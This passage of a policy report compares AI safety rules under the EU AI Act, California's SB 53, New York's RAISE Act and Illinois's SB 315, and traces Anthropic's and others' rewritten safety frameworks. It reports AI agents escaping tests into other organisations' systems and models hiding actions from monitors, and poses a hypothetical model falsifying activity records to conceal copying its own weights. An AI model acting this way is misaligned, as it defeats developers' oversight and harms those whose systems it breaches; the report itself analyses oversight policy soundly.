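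But outsiders cannot check the regulator's work. If officials overlook a flawed test in a confidential report, no academic can point it out. Public statements also reach the company's own engineers, who may be the only people able to recognise a false one. Those engineers may never see what their employer sent to the regulator. Anthropic's design would therefore probably be better at exposing false public claims, and the EU's at exposing weak evidence for true ones, but neither would reveal a danger that the company had failed to notice.

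### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Article 101 of the Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company can also be fined up to the same cap for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

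The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Companies with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

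It is unclear whether companies had to answer these requests. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that requests would become mandatory in August. But the AI Office titled the documents "Simple request for information", and under EU competition law a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it may not answer falsely. This made little practical difference, since Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied.

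The requests came after agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Officials quoted by Foo (2026) on 31 July said both companies had told the Commission about incidents before they became public. In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary submissions insufficient and that the Commission was investigating them. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not verify it. "Investigating" may overstate the legal position. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes information requests as a step before any formal investigation, and on 9 November Virkkunen was still saying that an investigation could follow.

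Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. If the exemption applies even when a test damages another company, the Code's commitment to report incidents throughout a model's life goes further than the Act. The lawyers' argument is weaker for any model that was already on the market when the test took place.

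On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Code's examples of what a model report should disclose already include a similar development, in which a model's written reasoning becomes less legible to humans.

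Virkkunen said that the two companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is a poor early result for a system meant to give the regulator more information than the public has. Her partial explanation was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In such cases, the Code's deadlines have not yet started.

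In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other civil society groups called for full enforcement, including fines and the removal of models from the market. They also complained, Uuk reports, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results itself. That would be a large task for the AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

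## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, September 2025 to January 2027

Laws in California, New York and Illinois combine disclosure on developers' websites, as Anthropic wanted, with disclosure to a regulator, as the EU mainly requires. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests, and confidentially report incidents and certain internal risks to a state office. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois has postponed its most demanding duties until 2028.

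### California's two tiers

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

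Under California's law, only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework. Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about its models, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. But the section on civil penalties covers only large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hid a reportable incident would break the law, yet the attorney general could not fine it under that section. New York and Illinois later adopted the same tiers, with the same gap in penalties.

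SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
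- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far lower than those in Anthropic's 2023 framework, which referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Legislature excluded risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public in a similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

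California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks, which Anthropic's July outline left out, but only if the model acts largely alone. An attack on a power grid would probably qualify if a criminal launched an agent and left it to work, but might not if the criminal directed the same model step by step, even if the blackout were just as bad.

### What California makes public

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. The framework describes how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews these assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It also covers risk assessment by outside parties, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use,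 including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The remaining topics are recognised standards, updates to the framework and internal governance.

The list in SB 53 is longer than the one in Anthropic's July outline and adds the protection of model weights. But a company only has to describe its approach. The law sets no minimum for the quality of a test, and a company could probably satisfy the item on outside parties by explaining that it rarely uses them.

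The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The second public document is a transparency report, due before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model. A system card meets the requirement if it contains the necessary information. A smaller frontier developer only has to give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which independent evaluators took part, and other steps taken to fulfil their frameworks. The company's own framework describes how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

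Companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the concern behind it allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

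### Confidential reports and critical safety incidents

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. They give the state information about internal deployment that the EU's AI Office largely lacks, but not the random test samples that the AI Office receives. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

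Incident reports go to the same office, and the public has no right to see those either. The duty depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
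4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model is the only incident that developers must report to California before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to tell the AI Office. Nor would a developer have to report a model that escaped and wrecked another company's servers, if the model injured nobody, did not deceive the developer and caused less than $1 billion in damage. It is therefore debatable whether the incidents in July 2026, when agents broke out of tests, were reportable.

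The deception clause also leaves a great deal to the company's judgement. If engineers find that a model has been hiding its actions from a monitor, the company must decide whether it did so during a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and whether this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that does not want to report can conclude that the risk is not materially higher, and an official who has received no report is unlikely to contradict it.

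A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents, including ones a company has not disclosed. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers may not learn which company was involved.

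### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

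SB 53 covers reports of a danger even if the company has broken no law, which goes beyond Anthropic's outline. The engineer in the earlier example, whose company lowered its required filter rate just before a release, could report the danger under SB 53 if she could reasonably connect the weaker filter to a catastrophic risk. A colleague in sales who saw the same documents would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which requires a violation.

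The whistleblower chapter has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It covers incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold, and thefts of model weights that lead to property damage but no injuries. This protects more employees but does not change what the company must report to the state.

California also made these rights easier to enforce. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can award her legal fees and issue a temporary order against the company. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported each month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not share a report with anyone accused in it.

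The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework.

### New York adds a regulator

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California adopted SB 53. The New York bill was tougher, with maximum fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also required an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing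 those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment removed the audit, cut the fines by 90% and replaced most of the text with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two tiers, definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and ten framework subjects as California's law. However, New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. A vague framework that complies in California could therefore fail in New York, though no court has yet decided how much detail is enough.

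The clearest addition is a shorter deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from waiting until it finishes its investigation to report. If a life is in imminent danger, the 24-hour rule applies, as in California.

New York also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services, to administer the law. Large developers pay its costs in proportionate shares. DIGIT receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk, and must produce an annual report from 2028. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, it has broad power to make rules. It could, for example, require companies to send it their frameworks or supply more information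 after an incident, without new legislation.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost the company $1,000 a day. The requirement is registration rather than licensing, because DIGIT does not have to approve a model before the company can use it.

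New York's governor announced in September that registration would start in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The state has since opened an online portal, and the deadline is 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

Summaries of internal risk are due every three months, as in California, but a company that wants a different schedule needs DIGIT's agreement. The National Law Review reports that current guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

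The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In November she announced an AI enforcement unit. DIGIT's ability to check what it receives will depend on its staff. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, only in September. Department of Financial Services employees were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to follow. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks and independently evaluate advanced AI systems.

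In one respect New York does less than California. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, on 6 July according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Sources also disagree about when the duties begin, which matters more. The Paypers mentions only the start of 2027, while American Legal Blogger has both the audits and the transparency reports starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) has the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules starting in 2027, and the framework and audit in 2028.

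Davis Wright Tremaine's reading matches the text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers need a disclosure statement from that day. The duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The legislature set no separate date for transparency reports, incident reports or summaries of internal risk, so those duties start on 1 January 2027.

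Most of the Illinois law again follows California's, including the whistleblower rules. Illinois shares New York's 72-hour deadline and its fines of up to $1 million and $3 million. Incident reports go to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Developers must renew the disclosure statement every year instead of every two. Illinois also requires the summaries in a large developer's transparency report to be machine-readable, which would make companies easier to compare by computer.

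The main addition in Illinois's law is an annual audit, which California and New York had considered and dropped. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois requires them two years earlier.

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

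The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated from its duties and why, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the two state authorities. If the authorities ask to see the report, the company can still redact it on the usual grounds, so the auditor may see evidence that no official sees.

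The audit supplies some of the verification that Anthropic's July outline lacked. An auditor could compare a published filter rate with the company's own test records and report any mismatch. But the auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, reports and statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit covers the handling of incidents mainly where the company makes promises about it in its framework. The auditor also has no duty to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company that promised a 75% filter rate and achieved it could pass.

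### The five texts compared

| | Anthropic, July 2025 | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Large developers; suggested figures of $100m revenue or $1bn spending | Signatories with models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP; full duties above $500m revenue | As California | As California |
| **Risks covered** | Weapons of mass destruction; harmful autonomy | Also cyberattacks, manipulation and damage to fundamental rights | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | As California | As California |
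| **Public documents** | Framework, system card, certification | Summaries, only where necessary to manage risk | Framework, system card | Framework, system card | System card; framework and audit report from 2028 |
| **Private reports** | None | Full framework, model reports, incidents | Summaries of internal risk, incidents | As California, plus disclosure statement | As New York |
| **Incident deadline** | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As New York |
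| **Outside audit** | None | No annual compliance audit; AI Office receives available outside evaluations | None | None | Annual from 2028 |
| **Redaction** | Company identifies and justifies each one | Allowed in public summaries without stated reasons; AI Office normally sees the full text | Company describes and justifies each one, and keeps the full text for 5 years | As California | As California; auditor sees the full text |
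| **Maximum penalty** | Amount left open; 30 days to correct a violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m under the AI Act, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | As New York |

The three state laws copy the central idea of Anthropic's July proposal, that each company writes the standard the state then enforces. The documents they require, the timing of the system card and the rule on redactions are also close to the proposal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

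The state laws go further than the July outline by requiring incident reports, covering internal use and, in California and Illinois, banning retaliation outright. The outline also left unclear what happens when a company openly fails its own test and releases the model anyway. Under all three state laws, the company can be fined for not following its own framework, and none of them includes the outline's 30-day right to cure. The amount depends on severity, so a minor departure might bring only a small fine.

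A company can legally lower its standard before releasing a model, but it must now publish the change and its justification. It could lower its required filter rate from 95% to 75% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and take until the following month to publish. Until then, readers of the system card might see that the model had passed without knowing that the test had become easier. The EU Code allows only five business days, but the explanation goes to the regulator.

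In several places the states ask for less than Anthropic did:

- **No certification.** A large developer summarises the steps it took to fulfil its framework, but doesn't have to declare formally that it complied. A prosecutor looking for a false statement therefore has less to work with.
- **No named officer.** The framework describes internal governance, but the company need not identify an executive with primary responsibility for compliance. Illinois comes closest, because its auditors must examine how the company designates and empowers senior staff.
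- **Higher revenue threshold.** A company with $300 million in revenue and $5 billion in annual spending might have had full duties under Anthropic's suggested figures, but the states exempt it from publishing a framework at all.
- **Fewer records.** Anthropic wanted companies to keep every version of their framework for five years. The states require this only for text that a company redacts. Illinois adds a longer period for audit reports.

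The revenue threshold is the most serious of these. Investors can finance a very capable model long before customers pay for it, and a company at that stage has strong reasons to move quickly. California has at least planned for a correction, since its Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions, including that of a large frontier developer.

### One company in three states

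Lawyers disagree about how much the laws differ in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, and Dunne (2026) argues that the states appear to have coordinated their laws intentionally, with California requiring transparency, New York creating an oversight office and Illinois requiring audits. The laws' shared definitions support the latter two readings, but a company still has to work out which state's version of each duty is strictest.

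A hypothetical company has $2 billion in annual revenue and sells a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in all three states. It has filed its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois by 1 January 2027. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, its engineers find that a copy of the model used for internal research has been falsifying its activity records, outside any test, to hide attempts to copy its own weights. They conclude that the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it meets the fourth part of the definition.

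The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March to report to DIGIT and the two Illinois authorities. California's deadline is 16 March, but there is little reason to wait, because all three states require the same basic information. In practice, the company has to plan around the 72-hour deadline, which runs through nights and weekends, so a report on an incident found on a Friday evening is due on Monday evening. If the engineers thought that someone might die, they would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by the morning of Tuesday 2 March.

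Suppose the managers finish their investigation first and report everywhere on 11 March. They would be on time in California and a week late in New York and Illinois. The two fines together could reach $2 million for a first violation and $6 million, or 0.3% of the company's annual revenue, for a later one. The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size would be about ten times as high. The state fines alone are unlikely to deter a company that fears losing customers or investors, but a lawsuit by an attorney general would also make the incident public.

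The company's quarterly summary for January to March should cover any assessment it made of this internal risk. The summary is due by 30 April under New York's guidance. The company can send the same summary to California and Illinois, where the default interval is also three months.

The company needs to publish only one safety framework for all three states, and New York's wording is the safest to follow because it includes the words "in detail". California already requires the framework, so the later start in Illinois does not give the company more time to prepare it. When the company releases its next model, it can use one system card for all three states, provided that the summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.

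From 2028 the company must also hire an auditor. The auditor checks compliance with Illinois law, but examines the same framework that binds the company in California and New York. If the auditor finds that the company released a model without running a test its framework required, the company must publish the redacted report on its website within 30 days. The attorneys general of the other two states could then read it and open their own cases, unless Congress had overridden the state laws by then.

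## How developers rewrote their safety frameworks, December 2025 to spring 2026

Since January 2026, SB 53 has allowed California to fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. A company with a voluntary framework could let the state enforce it, or write a separate one to comply with the law and keep the original voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote a separate one. Anthropic then rewrote its original framework and withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

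### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. For each risk, it sorts models' capabilities into tiers and describes the safeguards. It also explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. By July 2026, Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026), a risk that the EU's Code covers but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not.

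Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains in force as a voluntary document. Anthropic wants the policy to reflect its own view of best practice, even where that differs from the law, and to stay short enough to concentrate on the worst dangers. In the policy, "catastrophic risk" means something like a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, which is much narrower than California's definition.

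The separation also has a legal advantage. SB 53 requires Anthropic to carry out the assessments, safeguards and security measures in its compliance framework, and to meet the act's reporting duties. But it does not require Anthropic to keep promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, including the public risk reports, their external review and any commitment to delay a model.

SB 53 applies in part to the voluntary documents, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. Anthropic would probably break no California law by failing to publish a risk report, but the attorney general might have a case if the company published one that hid a dangerous test result.

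In December, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because under the law "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". A developer can still weaken the framework the law requires if it explains the change publicly. Two months later, Anthropic openly weakened its voluntary policy.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an exception to this commitment through the earlier versions. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass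 one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contains the pledge. It sets four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new and far more destructive ones, opportunities for AI systems to commit sabotage, and automating research. For each, Anthropic lists what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

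The two lists differ most for the more dangerous capabilities. At the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. It expects this to require roughly level 4 on a security scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Level 4 is meant to keep state-level attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, extended to more kinds of misuse.

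Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
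- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would feel the most pressure to release a model early. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a similar cost, but does not promise to delay a model while it does so.

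### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The thresholds had also proved hard to apply, and Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely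 to persuade them, and the priority in Washington had become competitiveness.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. RAND says its level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is currently impossible to reach and will likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own upper levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

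Another reason, according to GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

One of Anthropic's old thresholds applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic removed the threshold,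 kept only a much higher one for automated research, and dropped the duty to write the case.

### The roadmap, the risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with more information about what it is doing. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One is to develop automated attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it.

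In April Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were early steps. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significant additional risks, including at least those the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Risk reports go further than system cards, because in them Anthropic must estimate the overall risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it.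 It must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report and any roadmap goals it missed.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each report and the release decisions that follow from it. If a release decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

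Anthropic's rules give outside reviewers a limited role. The company must commission a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. No model met the first condition in February, although the company was already running trial reviews. A reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost unredacted report, and can publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information. But the reviewer has 30 days to comment and receives the report up to a week after the board does, so Anthropic could decide to release a model before the review is finished. The company hopes to reverse this order eventually.

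About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### How critics read the change

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also pointed out that the rewrite did not lower any safeguard already in place.

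They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that a company believed its own warnings, and could have moved governments to act. A risk report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would not have the same effect. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports. They argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it. The company published a broader legislative proposal that June.

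The policy's history gives some support to the harsher reading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of earlier changes. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold safety margin in its testing schedule because it could not predict capabilities precisely enough to set one. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Each change had a plausible technical reason, but all three made the policy less demanding.

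Williams and Freund's argument for honesty is convincing about the pause, since a promise with such a broad exception was never reliable, but less convincing about the new measures. As they note, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions, and it could have made further promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap or board approval for its most capable models.

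### Four revisions by July

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it; clarifies the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers |
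| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction; limits fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Version 3.2 partly addresses the criticism about self-reporting by letting the Trust demand a review that the policy would not otherwise require. Under version 3.3, a model reaches the threshold for new weapons when it can replace the scarce human experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Under version 3.0, a model only had to be able to "significantly help" such a team.

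The research threshold matters most, because the mandatory external review and both promises to delay depend on it. Since July, a model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computation and algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and doubling the speed would make it 81-fold.

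Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This suits a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. It also means that models could do much of the company's research without triggering an external review, as long as they had not replaced the whole research staff and other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

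### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers differ from Anthropic, and from one another, in which dangers they consider and how firmly they commit to responding. The table is based on the framework texts in METR's December 2025 survey.

| Company | Risks covered | Response to a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Does not deploy a model at its High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at Critical, requires them during development |
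| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Sets levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards; has conditions for halting both deployment and development |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
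| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Rates each capability low, medium, high or critical, and chooses safeguards accordingly; has conditions for halting both deployment and development |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Lists numerical thresholds that it "may utilize"; has conditions for halting deployment but not development |

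Google DeepMind's list of risks is the broadest, and Meta's is the narrowest. Meta counts a danger only to the extent that its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the same model could pass more easily once competitors offered something similar. Meta's list also omits loss of control, which California's SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. To comply, Meta would probably have to address that risk in an expanded framework or a separate one.

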